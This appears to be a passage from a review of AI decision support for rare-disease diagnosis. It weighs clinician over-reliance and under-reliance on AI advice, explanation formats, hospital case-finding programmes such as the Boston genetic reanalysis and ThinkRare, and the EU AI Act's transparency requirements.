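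The reasoning also did not make up for a list that lacked the correct disease. When the disease was missing, the odds that a physician's answer would fail to improve were 46 times as high as when it was present. After the physicians had read the reasoning, the ratio was 54. The 95% confidence intervals were extremely wide: 6.2 to 5,868 for the list and 7.3 to 6,921 for the reasoning. Intervals like these usually arise when almost everyone in one group has the same outcome, so probably almost no one improved when the disease was missing. The direction of the effect is clear, but 46 and 54 are very imprecise estimates of its size.

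The ratios also count both answers that stayed the same and answers that got worse as failures to improve. Some answers did get worse, but much of the effect may be that a list without the right disease gives no help. Physicians rated the bad lists poorly, but only after the researchers had told them the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that the physicians had noticed the error in time.

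The order of the steps may have reduced the effect of the reasoning, because everyone read it last, after giving two answers, and may have been reluctant to change again. No group reconsidered the cases without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

### Rejecting right answers

Clinicians can also lose the benefit of AI by ignoring good advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians in China were asked to diagnose 40 rare diseases from short written cases. Later the same day, they diagnosed all 40 again after seeing advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave a first diagnosis, five alternatives and a brief rationale. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among the 27 intermediate physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among the 15 senior ones.

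The senior physicians gained about as much as the others, unlike the haematologists in Chengdu. This is probably because even experienced orthopaedic physicians have seen few cases of each rare disease in the set, many of which are genetic or neuromuscular.

The physicians gave 1,680 pairs of answers, one before and one after seeing the advice. The answer changed from wrong to right in 435 pairs and never changed from right to wrong. This is only limited evidence that the physicians resisted bad advice, because they had few chances to be misled. Claude's first diagnosis was wrong in only four of the 40 cases, and most physicians in both groups had got those four wrong before seeing the advice.

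The evidence that physicians rejected good advice is clearer. Their final answer was still wrong in 437 pairs, although copying Claude's first diagnosis every time would have scored 90%. Claude's four mistakes can account for at most 168 of these wrong answers (four cases for each of 42 physicians). So on at least 269 occasions, a physician ended with a wrong diagnosis after seeing the right one at the top of the list. The rationales did not persuade the physicians on these occasions, but every physician received them, so we can't tell whether more would have rejected the right answer without them.

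A trial published in 2024 had a similar result with general cases. According to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

The gains in the orthopaedic study may overstate the benefit in practice. The physicians could not look anything up in either round, so the study compared using Claude with relying on memory. A doctor who suspects a rare disease would normally consult a reference or a colleague. The physicians in the study might also have improved a little just from seeing the same cases twice. Li and colleagues wrote the cases from descriptions in a national registry, which may have made them tidier than real cases. Nobody checked the rationales for errors.

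### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. The largest experiment on whether explanations reduce this bias used common conditions. In a 2023 JAMA study, Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received explanations with the AI predictions and 231 received predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps of the chest X-ray, similar to the saliency maps in the face experiment.

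The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. Models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heat maps showed that these models were responding to irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement could be due to chance. Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased.

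A general model that misreads every patient with Fabry disease in the same way is also systematically wrong about one group, but its explanations would probably help clinicians less than those in the JAMA study. Most clinicians know that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia, so the heat map gave them a fair chance of spotting the mistake. A heat map highlighting thickened heart muscle in a patient with Fabry disease would not help them spot the model's mistake in this way.

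Later research on explanations has not produced a clear remedy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight of the studies it examined (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had saliency maps. The last increase was not statistically significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its researchers tested only correct advice. An explanation that makes all advice more persuasive, including wrong advice, would do well in such a test but could be dangerous in practice.

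Experience offers some protection against wrong advice. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating 19.8% of the time, compared with 79.7% when the suggestion was correct. The figures for the most experienced were 45.5% and 82.3%.

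The early run of correct suggestions resembles a hospital's experience with a general model. Clinicians may see the model perform well on common conditions for months before they meet a patient with a rare one. By then they have good reasons to trust it, but those reasons are based on patients with common conditions.

Explanations do not necessarily prompt clinicians to check each case for themselves. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed ten Italian clinicians predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed to go to hospital, with three kinds of explanation for each. The clinicians knew that some predictions would be wrong, and half were, but on average they agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they accepted 72% of the wrong ones. The explanations may not have caused this, since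 nobody saw the predictions without them. The wrong predictions also seemed to involve borderline patients, about whom reasonable doctors could disagree.

### Other formats of explanation

One reply to these results is that heat maps are poor explanations and better ones would work. The best evidence for this is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave every radiologist the same 20 cases, with scans. The first group worked without AI. The second received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, the third a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

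| Format | GPT-4's first diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 percentage points better than a diagnosis alone, and it helped both general and specialised radiologists. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning let radiologists check the model's logic and override its mistakes.

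The results only partly support this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, roughly the same as those who saw a diagnosis alone. The reasoning seems to prevent over-reliance much better than the list, but no better than giving no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists in that group had better advice to follow.

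The researchers tried to allow for this in two ways. After a statistical adjustment for whether GPT-4 was right, the reasoning still had an advantage. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant. Radiologists who saw the list scored 95.8%, and those who saw the reasoning scored 94.0%. This doesn't prove that the format is unimportant, because the excluded cases included some in which the advice could have made the most difference. But it makes it hard to say how much of the 12.2 points came from the explanation.

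The experiment left out cases that a panel of radiologists considered too difficult, such as very rare diagnoses known only from case reports. Step-by-step reasoning is easiest to check when the reader knows the disease, so a radiologist who can spot a mistake in an argument for brain metastases may be unable to judge a similar argument about a disease reported in only four patients.

Lists carry a particular risk for patients with rare conditions. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which people shown a branching diagram of possible causes tended to overlook causes missing from it. A list of five diagnoses can seem complete, so a doctor may choose the best of the five even if none fits well. Lists from conformal prediction could have the same effect, since they tend to leave out rare conditions more often than common ones. Stating how often such lists miss the true diagnosis might help,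 but none of these experiments tested this.

Another format is the counterfactual explanation, which shows how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. In another of the studies that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated highly, 118 people who were not medical experts compared counterfactuals with two kinds of feature attribution. They understood and trusted the counterfactuals more, but greater trust helps only when the model is right. The software could not produce a counterfactual for a rare condition outside the model's list of labels.

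Clinicians' preferences are a poor basis for choosing an explanation format. In the study by Bergomi and colleagues, clinicians preferred the simplest format, a chart of Shapley values, but the researchers suspect that its simplicity could encourage over-reliance. In the orthopaedic study, physicians' opinions of the tool were almost uncorrelated with how much it improved their accuracy (−0.06).

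### Confidence figures and warnings

In the face experiment, wrong predictions lowered the geneticists' accuracy by about 21 percentage points, even though all of them saw the network's probabilities. Displaying the AI's confidence might warn clinicians about doubtful answers, but the network could also be highly confident in a wrong answer, as it was for the child with Kabuki syndrome. The high percentage then made the mistake more convincing.

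Some researchers are trying more direct warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six vignettes alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1. According to the registry record from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the intervention combines information about the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case.

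These signals could mislead clinicians about rare cases, whatever their effect on ordinary ones. If a model is right 90% of the time overall but 20% of the time for one condition, reminding clinicians of its overall accuracy encourages them to trust it too much for that condition. A green signal based on badly calibrated confidence would do the same. For the woman with Fabry disease, a note that nobody has tested the sepsis model in people with her condition would be more accurate than a colour, but none of these experiments tested such a note.

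Clinicians could also look for evidence against the AI's answer before accepting it. A list of alternatives is partly meant to encourage this, but in the radiology experiment it was associated with more over-reliance. Li and colleagues warned all their physicians that Claude's suggestions might be incomplete or wrong, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with and the warning's effect is unknown.

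A more specific prompt might work better, such as asking the doctor to name one finding that the proposed diagnosis does not explain. This helps with rare conditions because a doctor can notice that a finding doesn't fit without knowing which diagnosis would fit. For example, a doctor who has never heard of Fabry disease could still see that high blood pressure does not explain burning pain in the hands and feet, and refer the patient. The prompt would fail when the rare condition looks just like the common one, or when nobody has recorded the finding that doesn't fit. The idea is plausible but untested, and a trial would need to include both right and wrong advice, since doctors who search for flaws may also reject more correct answers.

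### From vignettes to patients

Vignettes make these experiments possible because researchers know the right answer and can control the advice, but vignettes can't show how often clinicians will be misled in practice. In the Italian study, the researchers chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, while in the orthopaedic study, Claude turned out to be wrong about 10% of the cases. Neither figure shows how often an AI system would be wrong about a hospital's own patients. In the haematology and orthopaedic studies, every patient had a rare disease, so the physicians never had to decide whether to suspect one, and the studies did not account for the downsides of investigating healthy people.

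Wrong advice could have a smaller effect in a clinic, because doctors can order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see how the illness develops, while the geneticists had to choose an answer from a photograph. The effect could also be larger, because doctors in a busy hospital have less time to think about each prediction than volunteers who know that someone is studying their decisions.

The timing of the AI's advice could also change the results. The geneticists, haematologists and orthopaedic physicians all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In a hospital, a risk score may already be on the screen when the doctor opens the record. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little afterwards. Early advice may therefore help more when it is right and do more harm when it is wrong.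 *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tests early advice in a more realistic setting, where the AI makes suggestions while physicians are still questioning a simulated patient, and reports signs of over-reliance.

A randomised trial with real patients gives a less worrying picture. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians had copied the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. Software trained to distinguish the notes of physicians who had PreA's help from those of physicians without it did little better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans also did not differ significantly. But the researchers compared the notes as a whole, not what physicians did when PreA was wrong. This comparison would be very unlikely to reveal a few wrong diagnoses caused by the chatbot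 in patients with rare conditions.

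## Hospital use and interviews

A few hospitals have used AI to look for rare diseases in their own patients and then checked its suggestions with laboratory tests. These studies come closer to everyday care than vignettes do, although most are small.

### The Boston reanalysis

A genetic test that finds nothing can still lead to a diagnosis years later, because researchers keep linking new genes and variants to diseases. Specialists rarely have time to review old cases, so a team from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard University and OpenAI tried a language model, o3 Deep Research, on 376 cases that earlier analyses had left unsolved. NEJM AI published the study in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) summarises it. OpenAI made the model and helped to run the study, so this account is not independent.

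For each case, the team gave the model the patient's age, gender and phenotype terms, a table of gene variants, and occasionally clinical notes. Alan Beggs, one of the researchers, explains in OpenAI's *How AI Helps Solve Medical Mysteries at Boston Children's Hospital* (2026) that a patient's genetic data may contain 500,000 variants. Analysts first removed the common ones, which left up to 10,000. The table listed how rare each remaining variant was, its predicted effect on the protein, and whether a public database classified it as harmful. Most cases included data from both parents, so the model could also identify which variants were new in the child.

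The model then proposed genetic explanations, usually between two and six, and gave its evidence for each. Beggs says that sometimes none was right. At least two team members reviewed each explanation using the criteria that clinical laboratories apply to gene variants. The team counted a diagnosis only if experts classified the variant as causing or probably causing disease, a certified laboratory confirmed it, and the clinical team gave the family the result.

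| Group | Cases | Diagnoses | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 | 6.6% |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| All | 376 | 18 | 4.8% |

The yield varied partly because some of these problems are more likely than others to have a single genetic cause. The figure for psychosis comes from two of 15 patients, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

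Clinicians elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the records that the team reviewed. Excluding them lowers the yield to 11 of 376, or 2.9%. These seven diagnoses did not give the patients a new answer, but they are good evidence that the model could find a diagnosis absent from the records it received.

The model's contribution is harder to judge. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as causing or probably causing disease, so simpler software that rechecks old cases against those databases might have found it. The team did not reanalyse a comparable group of cases without the model.

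One diagnosis would have been hard to find by looking up variants. For a child with early psychosis, the model linked a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The table did not list the deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it. Another patient learned the cause of her muscle weakness shortly before her 28th birthday, after a search of nearly 20 years.

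### Solved cases and confidence scores

Before testing the model on the unsolved cases, the researchers tested it on patients whose diagnosis they knew. In two of the test sets, they ran it twice on each case. Both runs were correct for 48 of 51 patients with various rare conditions and for 45 of 57 with neuromuscular disease. In another 15 cases, the model named the correct gene in all 15 and found both disease-causing variants in 12.

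These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers used solved cases to improve their instructions to the model. Solved cases also have an answer that experts could find. In many unsolved cases, the cause may be missing from the data or still unknown to science.

The model also gave a confidence score with its answers. In the solved cases, the researchers averaged the minimum score from each case. The average was 85.6 when the model was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was incorrect or unknown. Reviewers used the scores to decide which candidates to look at first.

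OpenAI states that the scores were not calibrated probabilities. Reviewers therefore cannot read a score of 85 as an 85% chance of being right.

The chance that a high-scoring answer is right also depends on the base rate of correct answers. Suppose that 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones score above 70. If 85% of all answers are correct, as might happen with solved cases, an answer that scores above 70 has a 98% chance of being right. If only 5% are correct, which is closer to the yield in the unsolved cases, that chance falls to about 32%. A reviewer should still start with the high scores, since 32% is about six times the base rate, but should expect most of those candidates to be wrong.

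Reviewers could see the scores while they assessed the evidence. They may have worked harder to confirm a candidate with a score of 90 than one with a score of 40, and given up too soon on some correct candidates with low scores. If so, high scores would seem more reliable in the unsolved cases than they were.

### The cost of false leads

The researchers did not measure how much work the false leads caused. If the model named two to six candidates in each of the 376 cases, it produced about 750 to 2,250 candidates for 18 diagnoses, or 42 to 125 per diagnosis. At half an hour each, reviewers would have spent 21 to 63 hours per diagnosis, which could be well worth it for a family that has waited 20 years. The half hour is a guess, though. Some candidates take a minute to dismiss, but Catherine Brownstein, another of the researchers, describes spending several hours on a variant before ruling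 it out.

The study also did not measure time saved, cost, clinicians' effort or changes in patients' care. It did not systematically look for several kinds of genetic change, including large rearrangements and changes present in only some of the body's cells. Nor did it test the models OpenAI has released since o3.

### Why this setting suits an unreliable adviser

The model was wrong or unhelpful in most of the 376 cases, yet 11 families received a new diagnosis from the study. This was possible because experts and laboratories could test each proposal before anyone acted on it. A wrong candidate took reviewers' time and perhaps required a laboratory test, but it did not change the patient's treatment. When the model missed a diagnosis, the case stayed unsolved.

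The model's explanations were also useful whether or not they reflected how it actually reached its suggestions, because geneticists can check the claims in them. For example, a geneticist can check whether a variant is absent from both parents and whether a paper links the gene to muscle weakness.

Laboratory confirmation can establish that a patient has a variant, but experts must still judge whether the variant explains the illness. The researchers found damaging variants in the genes *HSPB8* and *CDK13* in patients whose symptoms did not perfectly match the best-known disorders of those genes. The model also generated the hypothesis that a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1* could cause vitiligo, a loss of skin pigment. The researchers considered this plausible enough to investigate but did not count it as a diagnosis.

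Many clinical decisions have no such check. If a general model gives the woman with Fabry disease a low risk of sepsis, her doctor has to decide within hours whether to give antibiotics, and no single test can confirm the answer in time. If the doctor treats her and she recovers, nobody will know whether she would have become seriously ill without treatment. The model could underestimate the risk for every Fabry patient for years before anyone noticed. A system that is right 5% of the time can be valuable for reopening old genetic cases, but it would be dangerous for urgent decisions like this one.

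### ThinkRare in Ottawa

The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario (CHEO) uses AI earlier in the search, to find children who may need genetic testing but have not been referred for it. Its program, ThinkRare, applies expert-written rules to about 300,000 patient charts, according to the University of Ottawa's *World-first AI algorithm at CHEO speeds rare-disease diagnoses for kids*. The program flags about five to ten patients a month. It prompts clinicians to consider a referral but does not name a disease.

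CHEO's *World-first ThinkRare algorithm helps family get early diagnosis of rare genetic disorder* describes a boy who had feeding, breathing and heart problems and had visited nine of the hospital's clinics. ThinkRare flagged him in September 2024, at age one. Five months later, genetic testing showed he had Char syndrome, which doctors have reported in only a handful of patients. He now has regular dental, hearing and vision checks because of the diagnosis. At the time, ThinkRare was a research project, and CHEO planned to start showing its alerts to clinicians in March 2025.

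By February 2026, clinicians had referred 41 of the flagged children for genetic testing. CHEO Research Institute (2026) reports that 70% of those with results had a rare disease. *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases* (Spichak, 2026) reports 21 diagnoses by August, with the same success rate. These figures imply that about 30 children had results, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. About a third of patients referred in the usual way receive a diagnosis.

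The comparison with ordinary referrals is less impressive than it looks because the two groups of children differ. ThinkRare selects children whose charts match a set of warning signs, and clinicians then decide which of them to refer. Ordinary referrals may include many children with vaguer problems. A strict filter tends to have a high success rate, but it also misses many patients.

Nobody has reported how many children ThinkRare misses. The University of Ottawa estimates that 1–3% of children have a rare genetic disorder, which would be 3,000 to 9,000 of the 300,000 patients. Many of them already have a diagnosis, but 21 is still small compared with the total. A doctor should therefore not be reassured when ThinkRare has not flagged a child. Alexandre White-Brown, the project's manager, told Spichak that records are worse for patients who are not white or who live in rural areas, so ThinkRare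 may miss more of these children.

### Prospective and silent trials

In a silent trial, a system assesses current patients but clinicians do not see its output, so it cannot influence care. Researchers can then compare the output with what happens to the patients. Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *RESCUE* using old records from Boston Children's Hospital. They screened 175,842 patients using only information available by the end of 2021, then checked who later had a genetic evaluation.

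Their system combined a modified version of ThinkRare's rules with a model trained on data from patients who had already had genetic tests or diagnoses. The rules alone flagged 1.5% of patients. Of the patients that both the rules and the model flagged, 26.5% went on to have a genetic evaluation, compared with 3.6% of a group with low scores that the rules did not flag. This result shows that the system can predict which patients doctors will send for testing, but not which patients had a rare disease. Because the model learned from past referrals, it may overlook the same patients as the doctors did.

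The researchers also asked a genetic counsellor to review the charts of 15 flagged patients who had not had an evaluation, without knowing which charts the system had flagged. The counsellor judged that 12 of them should be contacted about testing. This is better evidence that the system can find patients whom doctors have missed. But with only 15 charts, the true share could be between about 52% and 96%.

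Searching for one particular disease is much harder. In *Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease*, Hersh, Cohen and colleagues (2022) looked for acute hepatic porphyria, a metabolic disease that causes attacks of severe abdominal pain and affects about one person in 100,000. They trained a model on 205,571 patient records, including only 30 known cases. From the 100 highest-ranked patients without a diagnosis, they picked 22 who had typical symptoms and no other explanation for them. Some of these patients had died or moved away, and some clinicians and patients declined to take part. Seven of the 22 had a urine test, and none of those seven had the disease.

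This result is weak evidence about whether the model works. The researchers had estimated that about 6% of the patients it identified would have porphyria, which is 400 times the rate in a random sample. If each of the seven had a 6% chance, there was about a 65% chance that all would test negative. The researchers would have needed to test 49 such patients for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Testing that many might be reasonable with a urine test that costs about $70, but not with an expensive or invasive test. ThinkRare has an easier task because it looks for any rare genetic disease, and as a group these are far more common than porphyria.

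Tests on old records can also make this kind of search look easier than it is. Researchers have to use records of patients who already have a diagnosis, and *Evaluating algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding* explains that doctors may record more of the relevant features once they know what the patient has. Using only records from before the diagnosis reduces this problem but does not remove it.

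If several hospitals pooled their results, a silent trial could also provide the missing test of how well general models work for patients with a known rare condition, such as a sepsis model used on people with Fabry disease.

### Interviews about trust

In *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people about computational phenotyping, which uses photographs of faces to help diagnose rare genetic conditions. Most belonged to the Minerva Initiative, an international group that works on or supports this technology. They included clinical geneticists, data scientists, people from industry and a spokesperson for a patient group. The interviews took place by phone or Skype in March and April 2019 and lasted up to an hour. Participants described their work with these tools, including strengths and weaknesses of the technology,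 and the researchers sorted their answers into themes.

The interviewees talked about trust in people and trust in the tool's accuracy, which the researchers call epistemic trust. They said patients need to trust the doctor who uses the tool, and doctors need to trust its developers. Several said commercial involvement could damage this trust, and one clinician avoided working with companies so that families would not suspect a conflict of interest. Interviewees thought trust in the tool's accuracy would come from evidence and experience. One compared it to trusting a stethoscope after nearly 40 years of use, and another wanted a randomised trial, as for a new heart drug.

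The distinction matters because a patient may accept an AI diagnosis out of trust in the doctor. If the doctor has no evidence that the tool works for the patient's condition, that trust is misplaced, even if the doctor is honest and caring.

Interviewees also said hospitals could check the tools by running them alongside existing methods for a time and by using genetic tests to confirm the tools' suggestions. One specialist warned that future doctors with less experience might follow the software blindly and make wrong diagnoses. A data scientist said that methods for rare diseases must work with data from fewer than 50 patients, which lowers confidence in the results.

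These views come from fewer than half of the 47 people the researchers invited, and many participants had a professional interest in the technology. Their comments about patients were mostly predictions, since the researchers did not interview a range of patients. The interviews also predate the language models that hospitals now use.

Larger and more recent studies report some of the same concerns. *Are the European reference networks for rare diseases ready* describes a survey that drew 423 responses from Europe's specialist networks for rare diseases. Respondents considered better diagnostic accuracy the most important potential benefit of machine learning, and most wanted its use to be optional but recommended. They had limited experience with it and said a lack of training limited its use. In *User and Developer Views on Using AI Technologies*, a dermatologist doubted there was enough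 evidence that AI would catch rare skin cancers, while a nurse practitioner expected the algorithms to be right every time.

### What clinicians want and what helps them

Clinicians' demand for evidence of accuracy is consistent with the experiments, in which correct advice usually helped physicians and wrong advice usually hurt them. But the methods clinicians expect to use to gather this evidence work poorly for rare conditions. For example, if a hospital runs a new tool alongside its existing methods for a year and sees two patients with the condition, it can compare the tool with those methods on only two cases.

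Many interviewees also wanted to know how the algorithms work, although one pointed out that experienced clinicians often cannot explain their own diagnoses either. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of a model's prediction that a patient's heart failure would soon worsen. Most preferred a chart of Shapley values because it was easy to read. They also valued counterfactuals, but found the third format, a short rule that is enough to produce the prediction, too superficial.

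As in the experiments, a format that clinicians like may not help them reject wrong advice. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the model when it was wrong.

The interviews and the experiments conflict most over human oversight. A data scientist in the study by Hallowell and colleagues expected clinicians to accept a tool's output when it agreed with them and question it when it did not. The orthopaedic physicians who rejected Claude's correct diagnoses did somewhat the same. But wrong predictions misled many of the geneticists in the face experiment, so disagreement does not reliably protect clinicians from error. Aranzazu Viñas, a researcher who studies how people use AI, told Spichak that mistakes may be even harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer.

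However, oversight can take very different forms. In Boston, at least two people reviewed each candidate against written criteria, and a laboratory checked the result. The reviewers had no urgent treatment decision to make. A doctor who sees a sepsis score at night has only the patient's notes, a few test results and perhaps a colleague to ask.

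## What clinicians can reasonably be told

A doctor who has to act on a risk score at night cannot repeat the Boston reviewers' checks and has to rely on the information that comes with the score. Experts disagree about what that information should be. Some argue that clinicians are owed reasons for every output, and others that evidence of reliability matters more. A third group would keep hard-to-follow models out of high-stakes decisions wherever a simpler one works as well.

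### Reasons for each output

One argument for giving clinicians reasons is that a doctor who follows a recommendation has to answer for the result, to the patient and sometimes to a court, and it is hard to defend a decision without knowing the grounds for it. Haas and colleagues add the practical argument that an explanation lets clinicians compare the model's grounds with their own knowledge, notice an implausible prediction and decide when to overrule it. They cite a study of sepsis treatment in which clinicians weighed parts of the AI's recommendations against their own judgement rather than simply accepting or rejecting them.

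Critics reply that reasons help only people who can judge them. In the experiments with clinicians, explanations often failed to help them reject wrong advice, and a doctor who has never seen a disease would find it hard to spot a flaw in an argument about it. Developers also rarely check whether their explanations work for the people who use them. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 heart studies, which found that almost half did not evaluate the explanations and only 11% asked healthcare professionals for feedback.

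A more modest version of the argument still holds despite this criticism. Clinicians do not need to judge a whole chain of reasoning if they can check claims in it with a laboratory test or by asking the patient. For rare conditions, they can more reasonably expect checkable facts about the patient and the disease than an explanation of how the model works internally.

### Evidence of reliability

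*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, by the philosopher Alex John London (2019), argues that medicine has never required explanations as strictly as critics of AI suggest. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They had good evidence that it worked, and London thinks AI should meet the same standard.

Convincing explanations can also be wrong. Doctors once gave patients certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. A hospital that insists on explanations might choose a less accurate tool because it offers a more convincing explanation.

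In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that a heat map does not show whether the model used the highlighted area sensibly. Clinicians have to judge that themselves, and they may assume that the model relied on the same features they would have. The researchers consider heat maps and other current explanation methods useful for developers looking for faults across many cases. For decisions about individual patients, they would rely on thorough testing.

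London recommends limiting AI systems to tasks for which testing has shown them to be reliable. Rare conditions are the hardest case for this position because they have the least evidence of reliability. Millions of people have taken aspirin, but a condition that affects one person in a million has about 60 patients in a country of 60 million, and a developer may find none of them. On a strict reading of the recommendation, a hospital would have to switch off the sepsis score for the woman with Fabry disease, and most diagnostic tools for most rare diseases.

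Switching a tool off protects patients from its bad advice but leaves them with the doctor's unaided judgement, which may be worse. In the external test of *RareLens*, for example, physicians recognised far fewer of the rare-disease cases than the AI system did. Supporters of London's view can reply that the hospital should at least know it is using an untested tool. That is reasonable, and it doesn't require any test results.

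Drug regulators face a similar shortage of patients. They often accept smaller trials for rare diseases, and can then give more weight to knowledge of how the disease works. If a disease results from a missing enzyme and a drug replaces it, improvement in ten patients is more convincing than it would be for a drug with no known mechanism. Similarly, a close match between a patient and a well-understood disease can support an AI's suggestion when there are too few test cases to show that the AI is reliable. An AI's reasons are therefore more valuable when there is less evidence that it is reliable, but only if they concern the disease and someone can check them, which rules out saliency maps.

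### Models that people can follow

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that an explanation added to a complex model can never be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model itself. If a simplified explanation agrees with the model for 90% of patients, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which patients those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. With structured data, such as a table of laboratory values, simple models often do about as well as complex ones.

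A simple model is especially useful when the patient's rare condition is already known, because the doctor can correct for it using knowledge that the training data lacked. Suppose a sepsis score adds two points for a creatinine level above 130. The woman with Fabry disease has a level of 150 on an ordinary day, so her doctor can see that the two points reflect her long-standing kidney damage and discount them. This correction is rough, because a rise from 150 to 190 could be a sign of sepsis, yet the score would still add only two points. But the doctor can see that limitation too, which would be much harder with a neural network.

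Rarity also makes Rudin's advice harder to follow. Rudin recommends an interpretable model when it performs as well as a complex one, but a small test cannot show whether it does. If a complex model gets 10 of 12 patients right and a simple one gets 7 right, the difference could easily be due to chance. Simple models are also much less competitive with complex ones on photographs, scans and free text. For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a new image with typical examples from the training data and show the user those examples. If the training data includes nobody with the patient's condition, the examples will come from patients with other conditions.

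### What the law requires

None of the main European or American rules specifically requires developers to report results for patients with rare conditions. The closest is Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices. Developers must give the hospital instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, but only "when appropriate".

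If a developer sells a tool for finding Fabry disease, a hospital could reasonably argue that it is appropriate for the developer to report results for Fabry patients. The argument is weaker for a general sepsis model, because its developer could reply that the intended group is all adult inpatients. The hospital may have a stronger argument under the duty to disclose foreseeable circumstances that affect performance, because a developer can foresee that a disease that permanently raises creatinine will distort a score that depends on creatinine. This reading is plausible but untested, because Article 13 does not yet apply.

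The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date in July 2026, along with an earlier one, 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. It also moved machinery out of the high-risk regime but kept medical devices in, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains. Many tools that hospitals already use may be exempt for longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a system already on the market is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

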